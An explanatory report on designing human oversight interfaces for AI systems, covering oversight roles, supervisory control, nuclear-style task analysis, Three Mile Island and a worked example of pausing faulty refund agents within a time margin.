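# Interface requirements for human oversight of AI systems: operators, overseers, maintainers and emergency roles

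## What an oversight interface is and who uses it

An oversight interface is the set of displays, alarms, controls, logs and communication links that people use to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Engineers have built similar interfaces for decades in nuclear power stations, aircraft and chemical plants, where a person supervises a machine that does most of the work. Hospitals, employers and taxi companies now use AI systems under similar supervision, and much of the advice on interface design still comes from work on the older machines.

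### Four people around one system

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital tool that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding in the brain. It highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage. The tool may miss a bleed or delay a diagnosis, and a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment.

The radiologist or emergency clinician on shift is the operator, the person who uses or runs the system for its routine work. She sees the scan, the highlighted regions and the score, interprets the image herself and quickly decides on treatment.

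An overseer watches the system's behaviour for risk and intervenes when necessary. In the hospital, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the model's performance. Their screens cover many patients at once and show past diagnoses, warnings of possible misdiagnoses, and trends in false positives and false negatives. If the pattern is worrying, the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected kind of case.

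A maintainer configures, tests, updates, repairs or restores the system or its interface. In this example, the maintainer is the developer who retrains the model. She needs to see which version is running and how it performed in tests. She also needs a way to take the tool out of service without clinicians mistaking a lack of output for a clean scan.

The published example has no emergency role, meaning a job that begins when harm is under way or imminent, so this report adds a fourth person to fill it. Suppose a patient whose scan received a low score collapses on the ward at night. The physician who responds may never have seen the tool's screen. She needs to know whether a person ever read the scan and how to get someone to read it now. Her only interface may be a line in the patient's record and a telephone number.

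Robotaxi companies have created an emergency role. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes an Event Response Team whose members are certified to coordinate with emergency responders and manage the aftermath of a collision. Only this team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026); the other remote staff advise the car but do not steer it. A firefighter at the scene also has an emergency role, although she does not work for the robotaxi company.

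Job titles are a poor guide to these roles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the remote staff "human overseers", while a report by Senator Markey's office (2026) on seven autonomous vehicle companies calls them remote assistance operators. An agent who answers a car's request for advice is an operator because she is helping to complete the ride. She is also an overseer if the company has assigned her to watch the car for risk and given her a way to act on what she sees.

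One person may hold several roles. A radiologist who uses an AI tool, spots a wrong result, overrides it and reports the pattern to the developers has been both operator and overseer within a few minutes, so her screen has to support both roles. When several people share one role, each may leave a problem to the others. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they filled in a planning template for an automated hiring system with two formally designated overseers. They tried the template in four domains, including air traffic control and insulin delivery. These paper exercises were useful for finding gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether overseers caught more errors.

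### Monitoring and intervention

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for action. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation must assign the job and train the person who does it, so a colleague noticing a fault by chance does not count as oversight.

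The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) has a similar definition but concentrates on real-time oversight, when a person can still act before a decision takes effect. Gaube and colleagues also include slower work, such as retraining a model after weeks of drift. Their wider definition suits interface design better because it means also specifying the safety officer's trend charts and the developer's test results.

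Monitoring and intervention can fail independently. For monitoring to succeed, the overseer has to receive the relevant cue in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires someone with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available action that addresses the risk in the circumstances.

Two of the EDPS's cases show the difference. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, and better displays would not have given it that power. The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, had controls. An automatic system sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly, and the pilots, who had little insight into it and inadequate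 training, hesitated or struggled to override it. Two fatal crashes followed, in 2018 and 2019. The aircraft's system was conventional automation, but the analogy with AI is close because in both cases a control is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the machine is doing.

### Supervisory control

The older literature calls this arrangement supervisory control, an idea that the engineer Thomas Sheridan has developed since the 1960s. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compares it to an office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then report back a summary of the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

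Their strict definition requires the computer to close a control loop. The computer senses the environment, acts on it and senses again, while the person sets the initial conditions, adjusts them from time to time and receives information. A robotaxi fits this definition. The broader definition also covers a computer that combines data into a display, or turns a person's commands into detailed actions, without itself responding to feedback. The head-CT tool fits this broader definition because a clinician acts on its scores. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may not be able to tell the two situations apart, because she sees and acts through the computer in both.

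Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. In larger systems the supervisor's work runs in a cycle:

1. She plans, which includes setting subgoals.
2. She instructs the computer.
3. She monitors how it carries out the instructions and makes small adjustments.
4. She intervenes where necessary.
5. She learns from the experience and plans better next time.

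The supervisor alternates between monitoring and adjusting at very short intervals, gives new instructions somewhat later, after an intervention, and uses what she has learned to revise plans over long periods. An interface designed only for monitoring and adjusting doesn't give her the history she needs to revise plans.

A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has another version of Sheridan's list, with six functions, because it separates diagnosing problems from monitoring and intervention. The separation is useful to designers. An alarm can alert the safety officer to an increase in missed bleeds, but to find out why, she needs the scans, the software versions and the dates of any changes.

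### The parts of the interface and the operating states

Displays show the system's condition and output. Alarms get people's attention. Controls let a person change what the system does, for instance by overriding one result or suspending the whole tool. Logs record what happened so that someone can reconstruct it later. Communication links connect people in different roles.

Nuclear engineering uses slightly different categories. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a guide for reviewing the human side of reactor designs, NUREG-0711 (revision 3, 2012), in which it asks applicants to identify the alarms, information, controls and "task support" that each task requires. Task support includes procedures, reference materials and tools. In the hospital, it might be a printed card with instructions for reading scans while the tool is down, and a designer should plan the card together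 with the screen.

What a person needs from these parts depends on the system's operating state. Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish four states, which are normal starting and stopping, normal operation, fault management, and being out of operation for maintenance or repair. They check each state against the five steps of the cycle and mark monitoring as relevant in all four. The NRC's guide has a longer list, which runs from start-up through abnormal and emergency conditions to severe accidents and adds safety-relevant work during maintenance and tests. Merging the lists gives five states that also apply to AI systems. Recovery should be a sixth, because restarting an AI system does not undo the decisions it made while it was faulty.

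| Operating state | What is happening | Example from the head-CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | The system is coming into service | Staff check that the intended model version receives images from the right scanner |
| Normal | The system works within its expected limits | Radiologists read scans with the help of flags and scores |
| Abnormal | Behaviour has departed from what people expect, but harm is not yet imminent | Scores shift after the hospital changes a scanner setting |
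| Emergency | Harm is under way or imminent | Patients with bleeds receive low scores and wait for treatment |
| Maintenance | People test, update or repair the system | A developer installs a retrained model |
| Recovery | People restore service and deal with what the fault left behind | Radiologists reread the scans from the faulty period |

### What makes a requirement testable

Suppose a specification for the tool reads: "The overseer can stop the system." Two testers could try this and reach opposite verdicts. One finds a button that works. The other finds that only the day shift has permission to press it, that scores already on the reading lists stay there, and that nothing on the screen confirms the stop. A more useful version would read:

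> When the tool is in the abnormal state, the senior radiologist on duty can suspend its scores for all head scans with one command at the reading workstation. Within 30 seconds, the scores disappear from every reading list, and the workstation shows "suspended" and the number of scans waiting for a human reader.

This version names the role, the operating state, the action, the time limit and the confirmation. The 30-second limit is made up for this example, but a tester can now put the tool into the stated condition and time a senior radiologist performing the action at the workstation.

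The ingredients are familiar from the NRC's guide, where the description of a task covers the action, the time available and the feedback that shows whether the action was adequate. For actions that matter most to safety, applicants work out the time available from the way the plant would respond to the accident, and the time required from a documented sequence of steps. The difference between them is the time margin:

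*time margin = time available before harm − time people need to act*

Suppose, in another invented example, that a wrong score will delay a patient's treatment unless the overseer suspends the tool within 20 minutes. The overseer needs two minutes to notice the problem, five to diagnose it and one to suspend the tool, which leaves a margin of 12 minutes. The NRC adds conditions that show why the requirement should include role and state. The sequence of actions may rely only on alarms, controls and displays that would work in the scenario, and the time estimate must include calling in any extra staff the sequence depends on. A stop command on a workstation that loses power together with the tool would fail the first condition.

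Robotaxi companies have not agreed on a time limit for remote assistance. Waymo reports a median one-way delay between car and agent of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The median doesn't show how slow the worst connections are, and the one-way delay excludes the time that the agent needs to understand the scene. Senator Markey's office found that delays varied across the seven companies, and took this to suggest that each was deciding for itself how much delay is unsafe. Every company also claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but the office notes that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this claim. The claim would be easier to check if the companies specified which advice counts as dangerous in each operating state and how the vehicle must respond to it.

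### Where AI systems strain the older practice

The NRC expects designers to name the readings that indicate whether each major function of a reactor is available, whether it is operating and whether it is achieving its purpose. Its example of the last is the level in the reactor vessel returning to normal. A designer can easily show that the head-CT tool is available and running, but no comparable gauge shows whether a low score was correct. People find that out when someone reads the scan or when the patient's condition makes it clear.

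AI systems also give varying outputs. A generative model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so one successful test is weak evidence that it works reliably. Gaube and colleagues note that some signs of trouble appear only across many results, so an overseer who inspects results one at a time could miss them.

The reasons behind an output are also hard to inspect. The EDPS recommends that systems give operators confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision. But Gaube and colleagues cite research in which explanations and transparency do not guarantee that people understand a system or intervene reliably. A requirement to display an explanation is therefore incomplete until someone has tested whether the explanation helps overseers make better decisions.

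An AI system's behaviour changes over time, through drift and updates, and the interval between development and deployment has shortened. An overseer who has learned where one version tends to fail may look in the wrong place when checking the next. Older practice also relied on people's better judgment in unusual conditions. In 1984 Sheridan and Hennessy reported a general belief that, for most complex processes, a human supervisor was far better than any computer at optimising in nonroutine circumstances. The EDPS now describes overseers who do not feel qualified enough to challenge a system that works on specialised data, and warns that a system may fail to hand over control even when it detects high uncertainty.

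Speed may be the hardest of these problems. Software agents, AI systems that take a series of actions on their own, can act faster than a person can read a record of what they did. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many models or agents interact, and that such systems may need guardrails before deployment. If people already have too little time to respond, a better display cannot fix that. The designer then has to slow the system down or give people an interface for setting its limits in advance.

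## From a full list of tasks to interface requirements

A designer can turn a vague sentence into a testable requirement by adding a role, an operating state and a time limit. Knowing which requirements to write is harder. If she starts from the screens people use every day, she can easily leave out a job that comes up once a year, such as restoring the system after a failed update. Nuclear engineers instead list what people have to do and derive the interface from that list.

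### The nuclear regulator's guide

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses NUREG-0711, its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, to check whether a company applying to build or modify a nuclear plant has taken account of what its staff can and cannot do. The review has twelve elements, including operating experience, task analysis, staffing, interface design, procedures, training and testing. The guide describes practices that NRC staff accept, but a company may propose others, because only laws, regulations, licences and orders set binding requirements.

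Revision 3, from November 2012, still appears to be the latest version. It is the newest on the NRC's list of revisions, last updated in April 2025. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) revises the companion guidelines on displays, alarms and controls, and still refers readers to revision 3 for the review procedures. Revision 3 is also the version in the NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (March 2026).

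That last document explains that the agency developed revision 3 for large light-water reactors, which make up the current US fleet. It warns that reviewers who apply revision 3 unchanged to other designs may do more work than the risk justifies and overlook what is new about the design. The NRC now wants them to concentrate on the human actions that matter most to safety and are hardest to get right. An AI system differs from a large reactor more than any small reactor does, so its designers can borrow the order of the steps but have to decide for themselves how much detail each one needs.

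### From functions to tasks

An imaginary online shop uses software agents to handle refunds. An agent reads the customer's message, checks the order and sends the money.

Under the NRC's method, the designers begin with the shop's goals, which are to pay customers what it owes them and to lose little money to mistakes and fraud. They then identify the functions that serve these goals, such as checking claims, paying refunds and limiting losses. They describe each function without yet deciding who or what will perform it.

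For each major function, the NRC asks designers to state its purpose, the conditions that call for it, and the readings that show whether it is working and when it can or should end. The shop needs to limit losses when, for instance, refunds go out for goods that nobody has returned. That function can end once engineers have repaired the fault and a batch of test refunds has come out right. If designers don't specify the readings for ending a function, the overseer may be able to pause the agents but have no way to judge when to restart them.

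The designers then allocate each function to people, to automation or to a combination. The guide has five levels:

- Manual control, with no automation.
- Shared operation, in which automation does some parts of the function and people do the rest.
- Operation by consent, in which automation takes over when a person directs it to, under close supervision.
- Operation by exception, in which automation works alone except in situations, defined in advance, that require a person.
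- Fully automatic operation.

The shop might handle refunds under $100 by exception and larger ones by consent. The NRC favours automating actions that must happen very quickly, are highly repetitive or need very precise control. If a pump stops and a response is needed within seconds, for example, operators are unlikely to notice and act in time. People should keep functions that depend on human knowledge and judgment. They should also keep a function if automating it would make them bored or reduce their situation awareness (perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and projecting what will happen next).

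Automating a function creates new work, because someone has to monitor the automation, detect when it degrades or fails, and take control if necessary. The NRC expects designers to include these duties in the allocation. Designers also have to consider the combined workload of all the duties they assign to each person. An overseer may be able to watch the refund agents or answer angry customers, but perhaps not do both on the evening of a sale.

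The designers then break the human part of each function into tasks, which the NRC defines as groups of related activities with a common objective. For each task, they work out the alarms, information, controls and support that a person needs. They assign the tasks to jobs, check the workload of each job, and use the results to design the interface, the procedures and the training.

### Which tasks to analyse and what to record

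The analysis has to represent every operating state on the NRC's list. A company need not analyse every task in detail, but it has to explain how it chose. The choice must include every human action that the plant's risk and accident studies identify as important. The NRC also wants it to cover:

- tasks that have bad consequences if someone performs them incorrectly
- new tasks, and old ones that people will now do in a significantly different way
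- monitoring automated systems that are important to safety, and using aids such as computer-based procedures
- recognising that automation has failed or degraded, and carrying out the backup response
- tasks that leave little time or impose a high workload, including administrative work that distracts people from monitoring
- safety-related work during maintenance, tests and inspections
- tasks that could endanger the workers themselves.

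An AI overseer mostly monitors automation and copes with its failures, and this is a growing part of a reactor operator's job too. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, expect operators of new reactors to take few manual actions in routine operation, so they want task analysis to cover rare but critical manual tasks and what operators need in order to understand automated behaviour. They also point out that the job depends on what the designers expect people to do when something unanticipated happens. An operator who has to intervene in a highly autonomous plant faces quite different problems from one who can only shut it down. The same choice arises with the refund agents, because overseers need to understand much less to pause all payments than to correct the agents' decisions while they work.

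After choosing a task, the analysts write a detailed narrative of what the person does. The NRC lists ten topics to consider where relevant. The right-hand column of this table applies each topic to the overseer's task of pausing the refund agents.

| Topic | What the analyst records | Pausing the refund agents |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Alarms and warnings | An alarm for an unusual rise in refunds |
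| Information | Readings, their units and precision, and feedback on whether an action worked | Dollars refunded per minute, and whether money is still leaving the account |
| Decision-making | The type of decision and the evaluations behind it | Whether the rise comes from a fault or from a product recall |
| Response | Actions, their order, frequency and accuracy, the time available, and any physical effort | One pause command within a few minutes |
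| Teamwork and communication | Coordination within the team, and messages about information or control actions | A call to the engineer on duty |
| Workload | Mental and physical demands, and tasks that overlap | The overseer is also handling complaints |
| Task support | Procedures, reference materials, tools and protective clothing | A card listing known causes of sudden rises |
| Workplace factors | Access, space, lighting, temperature and noise | The overseer works at home on a small laptop |
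| Situational factors | Stress, time pressure, extreme conditions and reduced staffing | One person is on duty during a holiday sale |
| Hazards | Possible injury to the worker | None that is specific to the task |

For most software, some of the entries about physical effort and protective clothing will be blank. The other entries are easy to overlook in an office. For example, a designer who tests the pause command on two large monitors may not notice that it falls below the edge of the laptop's screen.

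The NRC also asks how tasks relate to one another. People can do some in any order or in parallel, while others must follow a fixed sequence or arise only under certain conditions. Analysts estimate how long each task takes, how many people it needs and what those people must know, and they update these estimates as the design develops. When a company replaces an existing interface, the analysts look for notes and other memory aids that users have added, since these suggest that the old design did not fully meet their needs. A spreadsheet that an overseer keeps beside the official dashboard may be similar evidence.

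### Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry became much more interested in task analysis after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the first pump stopped. Up to this point, the equipment had worked as designed.

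The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of its capacity, through this valve and a drainage line.

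The operators also had trouble with the backup water supply. Three emergency pumps had started automatically, and an operator saw that they were running, but he did not see two lights showing that a closed valve was blocking each supply line. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Staff had closed both valves two days earlier to test the pumps, and investigators could not establish whether anyone had reopened them. After eight minutes, an operator found the valves closed and opened them. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it distracted the crew while they were looking for the main problem.

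About 100 alarms went off within minutes. One operator later told the inquiry that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away, because it gave him no useful information.

Meanwhile the readings seemed to contradict each other. Pressure in the cooling system was falling, which indicated a leak, but the water level in one tank was rising because steam was pushing water into it. The operators had learned in training never to let the system fill up completely, so they cut back the emergency water. They also dismissed the high temperature of the pipe below the relief valve. According to one procedure, 200°F meant that the valve was open, but a leaking valve had kept the pipe near that temperature for some time during normal operation, so the operators had learned to ignore high readings. Recorded readings during the accident reached 285°F.

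The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island attributed the accident to human, institutional and mechanical failures. It found that equipment failures contributed to the staff's failure to recognise the true condition of the plant, and that their training had left them unprepared, so a better panel might not have been enough. In the 1980s a contractor for the NRC asked a group of specialists how far a broad programme of human factors rules could reduce human error. They estimated a 60% reduction overall. Interfaces accounted for 3% to 18% of the benefit, depending on how the analysts treated overlaps between measures, and training for 22% to 42%. These figures were expert opinions rather than measurements, but the specialists clearly did not think that interface design alone could achieve the reduction.

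Even so, the accident shows which tasks an analysis of normal operation would leave out. After a shutdown, someone has to confirm that the relief valve has closed, and needs to see the valve's position or the flow through it. Someone else has to confirm that emergency water is reaching the steam generators, which a light showing that a pump is running cannot confirm. After a test, the maintenance crew has to return the valves to their proper positions and make sure their tags do not hide anything. Rules for new US reactors now address the first two kinds of problem. The requirements in the NRC's 2026 guidance include direct indication of the status of safety equipment and an automatic bypass indication, which is a display showing that a safeguard is off or out of service.

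The overseer's screen for the refund agents could have the same fault as the valve light. If it changes to "paused" as soon as she sends the command, it shows only that she sent it, and payments already in a queue may still be going out.

### Three kinds of task analysis

In hierarchical task analysis, the analyst divides a goal into smaller goals and steps, with a plan for the order in which people carry them out. For example, "stop a refund fault" might break down into confirming the rise in refunds, finding the cause, sending the pause command and checking that payments have stopped. A designer can go through the resulting tree branch by branch, work out what display or control each step needs, and attach a time to each step.

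*Cognitive Task Analysis*, a research report for the NRC by Roth, O'Hara and colleagues, describes four limits of such traditional methods. They concentrate on observable behaviour, although a supervisor's work is mostly thinking. They tend to describe how designers and trainers believe people should work. They can identify a lack of time or too many simultaneous activities, but little else about what makes a situation difficult. They also suit planned work better than unanticipated events. In the refund tree, most of the difficulty is in "finding the cause", which appears as a single box.

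Cognitive task analysis identifies the mentally demanding parts of a task, the knowledge and strategies that allow people to do it well, and the errors they are likely to make. The analyst can ask experienced staff to go back over a real incident, watch them at work, or have them think aloud while they deal with a simulated incident. At the shop, she might learn that experienced overseers first check for a product recall, and that recall notices are on a website they cannot open from their workstation. The interface then needs a link to those notices, a requirement she would not have found by watching mouse clicks. In goal-directed task analysis, one version of the method, the analyst records the decisions needed to reach each goal and what a person must perceive, understand and predict to make them.

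The method works best when there are experienced people to question, but a new kind of system has none. Roth and colleagues suggest talking to the developers and studying similar systems instead. Updates to an AI system can create the same problem, because even an experienced overseer may be new to the current version. What people say in interviews may also differ from what they do, which is one reason to combine interviews with observation.

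Roth and colleagues class cognitive work analysis as a form of cognitive task analysis, but it starts with a description of the work domain, meaning the system's goals, the functions that serve them, the means available and the constraints on what anyone can do. Four further analyses cover the control tasks, the strategies for carrying them out, how work is divided and coordinated, and the skills workers need. For control tasks, the analyst often draws a decision ladder, a diagram that runs from detecting a change, through identifying the system's state and choosing a goal, to planning and acting. The analyst can leave open whether a person or a machine will do each part.

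This produces a map of what has to remain true for the system to do its job, whatever has gone wrong. The method doesn't specify how to gather the information, so the analyst has to borrow interviews and observation from other methods. The map also doesn't show how many minutes a person needs to pause the agents. The shop would also want a task tree to work out the timings, and interviews to understand the difficult decisions.

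Roth and colleagues likewise present the cognitive methods as a supplement to the traditional ones. They relied mainly on handbooks and published research, did no new experiments, and found no standards for cognitive task analysis. Their advice concerns reactors, so applying it to software agents is an extension, though a plausible one, since both jobs consist largely of supervising automation.

### Events that nobody listed

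A list of tasks is an incomplete basis for an interface because it cannot cover events that nobody has imagined, and those events may cause the worst accidents. The crew at Three Mile Island later described a combination of events that they had never met in operation or in simulator training. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that traditional methods handle unanticipated situations poorly and that these situations can pose the greatest risk to safety. The problem is greater for AI systems because they are updated frequently.

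Designers can partly address this problem by supporting functions and constraints as well as known tasks. A reactor core has to stay under water, so the amount of water leaving the cooling system matters whichever valve has failed. A display that compared the water going in with the water coming out could have helped a crew who had never thought of a stuck relief valve. This suggestion benefits from hindsight, and such a display would need reliable measurements of both flows. But designers have put the idea into practice, and Roth and colleagues include an example, a display for the condenser of a boiling-water reactor derived from an analysis of the work domain.

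The shop has a similar balance. With a few exceptions, every refund should match an order, not exceed the price, and follow the return of goods. A screen that compares the money refunded with the value of the goods returned would reveal many faults, including a bad update, a duplicated message or a new kind of fraud, without the overseer having to know in advance which one to expect. A pause command that works regardless of the cause has the same advantage.

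The reply has limits too. If the agents began turning down honest customers, the shop would pay out less and the screen would show an improvement. The designers would need a second measure to show whether people are paid what they are owed. Some AI systems also have no natural balance to display. A chatbot that gives medical advice can produce a fluent wrong answer without breaking any constraint that a simple gauge could measure. Overseers of such a system will catch fewer unlisted events from displays of functions and constraints, and will depend more on people who check samples of the answers.

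### Refund agents: who does what, and how fast

The shop's designers can now work out what each person has to do in each operating state. The operator is a customer service worker who handles the cases that the agents pass on. The overseer watches for faulty or fraudulent refunds. The maintainer is an engineer who updates the agents. The emergency role belongs to someone outside the shop, a manager at its payment provider who can block payments.

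| Operating state | Operator | Overseer | Maintainer | Emergency role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Checks that new requests reach the agents | Checks the refund limits and tries the pause command | Confirms which version is running | Confirms the contact numbers |
| Normal | Handles the cases that the agents pass on | Watches totals and checks a sample of refunds | Reviews error logs | Takes part in drills |
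| Abnormal | Reports refunds that look wrong | Diagnoses the problem and pauses payments | Looks for the faulty rule or update | Stands ready for a call |
| Emergency | Tells customers about delays | Calls the payment provider if the pause fails | Cuts off the agents' access to the account | Blocks payments |
| Maintenance | Processes urgent refunds by hand | Watches more closely while a safeguard is off | Tests the update on dummy accounts | Learns which shop controls are out of service |
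| Recovery | Answers customers who received wrong amounts | Checks the first refunds after the restart | Restores a version that has passed its tests | Lifts the block and tries to recall payments |

An empty cell is acceptable if the designers can explain it. The table is most useful for comparing cells. In an emergency, three people can stop payments in different ways, so each needs to see what the others have done. Otherwise the payment provider may lift its block while the faulty agents still have access to the account. The overseer may have to call the provider because her workstation has failed, so the phone number has to be available elsewhere too. During a pause, an operator who sees that a refund has not gone out may submit it again, and the customer will be paid twice after the restart, so the operator's screen also has to show the pause.

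To turn a cell into a requirement, the designers need times. Suppose that a fault causes the agents to issue 12 wrong refunds of $50 every minute. The shop can tolerate a loss of $6,000 from one fault. Below that figure it treats the fault as abnormal, and above it as an emergency. The time available follows from the rate of loss:

*12 refunds × $50 = $600 a minute*

*$6,000 ÷ $600 a minute = 10 minutes*

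In the first version of the design, the alarm sounds three minutes after the first wrong refund. The overseer takes one minute to notice it and four to diagnose the fault. She then has to ask the refund manager for permission to pause, which takes three minutes, and stopping the payments takes one more:

*3 + 1 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 12 minutes*

The time margin is 10 − 12, or minus two minutes. By the time the payments stop, the shop has lost $7,200. Training the overseer to click faster would not help much, since stopping takes only one of the twelve minutes.

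If the overseer can pause payments without permission, she needs nine minutes, so the loss is $5,400 and the margin is one minute. The shop required permission because a needless pause delays money that customers are waiting for. But the shop can still pay a late refund, while it may never recover a wrong one. A sensible compromise is to let the overseer pause payments on her own and leave the decision to restart them to the manager.

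One minute is a thin margin. The NRC expects a company to justify the size of its margin and to assess the uncertainty in the time estimates it is based on. These estimates may come from operator interviews, past experience, mock-ups, computer models of human behaviour or expert panels. The company has to guard against bias when it relies on expert judgment, and it has to time mental steps such as diagnosis separately. In the shop's case, the time for diagnosis is the least certain. If diagnosis takes six minutes instead of four, the overseer needs 11 minutes in total, and the loss reaches $6,600.

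The designers could make more time available. An alarm that sounds after one minute would increase the margin from one minute to three but would probably produce more false alarms. A limit of six refunds a minute would double the time available to 20 minutes but slow service on busy days. The designers could also revisit the allocation of functions and have the software pause payments automatically at a set loss. That would suit a fault ten times as fast, which would leave only one minute in total. The automatic rule would still need a way to tell a fault from a product recall, which the designers had given to a person because it takes judgment.

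If the shop keeps the overseer's pause and accepts the one-minute margin, the requirement could read:

> When the refund agents are in the abnormal state, the overseer on duty can pause all refund payments with one command at her workstation, without asking for permission. If the agents issue 12 wrong $50 refunds a minute, an alarm reaches her within 3 minutes of the first wrong refund, and she can notice the alarm, diagnose the fault and stop all payments within 9 minutes of that refund. The workstation shows "paused" only after the payment provider confirms that no refunds are leaving the account. It also shows the number and value of refunds paid in the past hour and the number of requests waiting. Until the refund manager restarts payments, requests stay in the queue and every operator's screen shows the pause.

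A tester can check the command, the alarm and the display in an afternoon. Checking the nine-minute requirement takes more work because it depends on a diagnosis by someone who does not know what has gone wrong. The tester has to recruit several real overseers, give them their usual other duties, and start the fault without warning.

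## How an overseer's needs differ from an operator's

At the online shop, a customer service worker and an overseer may both open the record of the same $50 refund. The worker wants to know whether this customer should get the money, while the overseer wants to know whether the agents have been repeating a mistake all morning, which she cannot tell from one record.

### Two jobs on one system

An operator tries to finish each case correctly, while an overseer tries to reduce the risk of using the system. To do that, she may have to make the operators' work harder, for instance by pausing refunds during a sale. A screen that shows only how many refunds the agents have completed would be little use to her.

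She also has to watch for patterns. Suppose the agents normally use an allowed exception to pay 3% of claims before the goods come back, and this week they pay 6% that way. She needs the weekly rate to notice the change, and probably the date of the last update to explain it.

An operator stays in practice by making dozens of decisions in a shift, while an overseer may go for months without pausing anything and then have nine minutes to do it. The overseer also needs some independence from the agents. An operator can reasonably start from an agent's suggestion, but an overseer who does the same is less likely to notice when the suggestion is wrong.

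For each difference, the table gives a requirement for the overseer's screen at the shop. The numbers are invented, and testers would still have to check that each requirement helps.

| Difference | Operator | Overseer | Requirement for the overseer's interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Finish the case correctly | Reduce the risk of using the agents | Shows wrong payments and wrong refusals found so far, beside the number of completed refunds |
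| Unit of attention | One refund | A pattern across refunds | Groups refunds by reason, amount and agent version, and opens any refund in a group with one click |
| Time horizon | Minutes | Minutes to months | Keeps 12 months of totals, with every update marked on the chart |
| Frequency of action | Dozens of decisions a shift | Rare interventions | Has a practice mode in which she can pause simulated payments |
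| Independence | Works from the agent's suggestion | Judges the agents from outside | Hides the agent's decision on a daily sample until she has recorded her own |
| Authority | Changes one refund | Pauses all refunds | Lists the commands she may use without permission and confirms their effect |
| Expertise | Knows customers and refund rules | Also knows how the agents tend to fail | Shows known faults of the current version and the shop's definition of a wrong refund |

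### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

Overseers also differ from one another. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the task layer, where people and an AI system do the work, from the oversight layer around it. They divide the oversight layer into at least three parts, which they illustrate with radiology.

In real-time oversight, a person stops, changes or overrides single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report for one patient. In systemic oversight, people look across many cases and change the system, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm. For example, a system designer watches for drift and eventually retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight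 as monitoring in real time, but this example fits poorly because patient reports arrive after the event. An officer who relies on them needs a dependable archive more than a live feed.

Overseers in every layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. With the head-CT tool, a radiologist's override may be the first sign of a wider problem. If the clinical safety officer finds similar errors accumulating, a governance committee may restrict the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead informs the digital health team and the vendor.

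An overseer who finds a risk she cannot reduce herself can flag it to another layer of oversight, but whether this helps depends on the information sent with the flag. From a count of overrides alone, the safety officer could not tell whether the model was drifting or a new radiologist was being cautious. The override command should therefore also send the scan, the score, the software version and a short reason. It should not take much longer than a plain override, or busy radiologists will stop using it.

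Gaube and colleagues also warn that overseers can introduce errors. In the most demanding form of oversight they describe, the overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves good ones alone, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. An interface that counts only the errors caught makes an overseer who overrides everything look effective, so it should also count needless overrides.

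### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what must be true of a person for her oversight to reduce risk. They give four conditions, which are together necessary and sufficient under their definition:

- Causal power means that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that she can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
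- Epistemic access means that she knows enough about her situation, including the risk, the actions open to her and their likely results.
- Self-control means that she can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Someone whose mind wanders because the job is so dull fails this condition, as does someone who has not slept.
- Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who overrides high rankings for applicants of colour has plenty of power and knowledge but fails here.

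Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. This gives them a short formula:

*effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions*

On this view, an organisation that names an overseer without giving her a working control or the necessary information cannot fairly blame her for the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment consistent with part of this view. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had such a choice. This result concerns how people felt, so it does not show that more choice would have prevented crashes.

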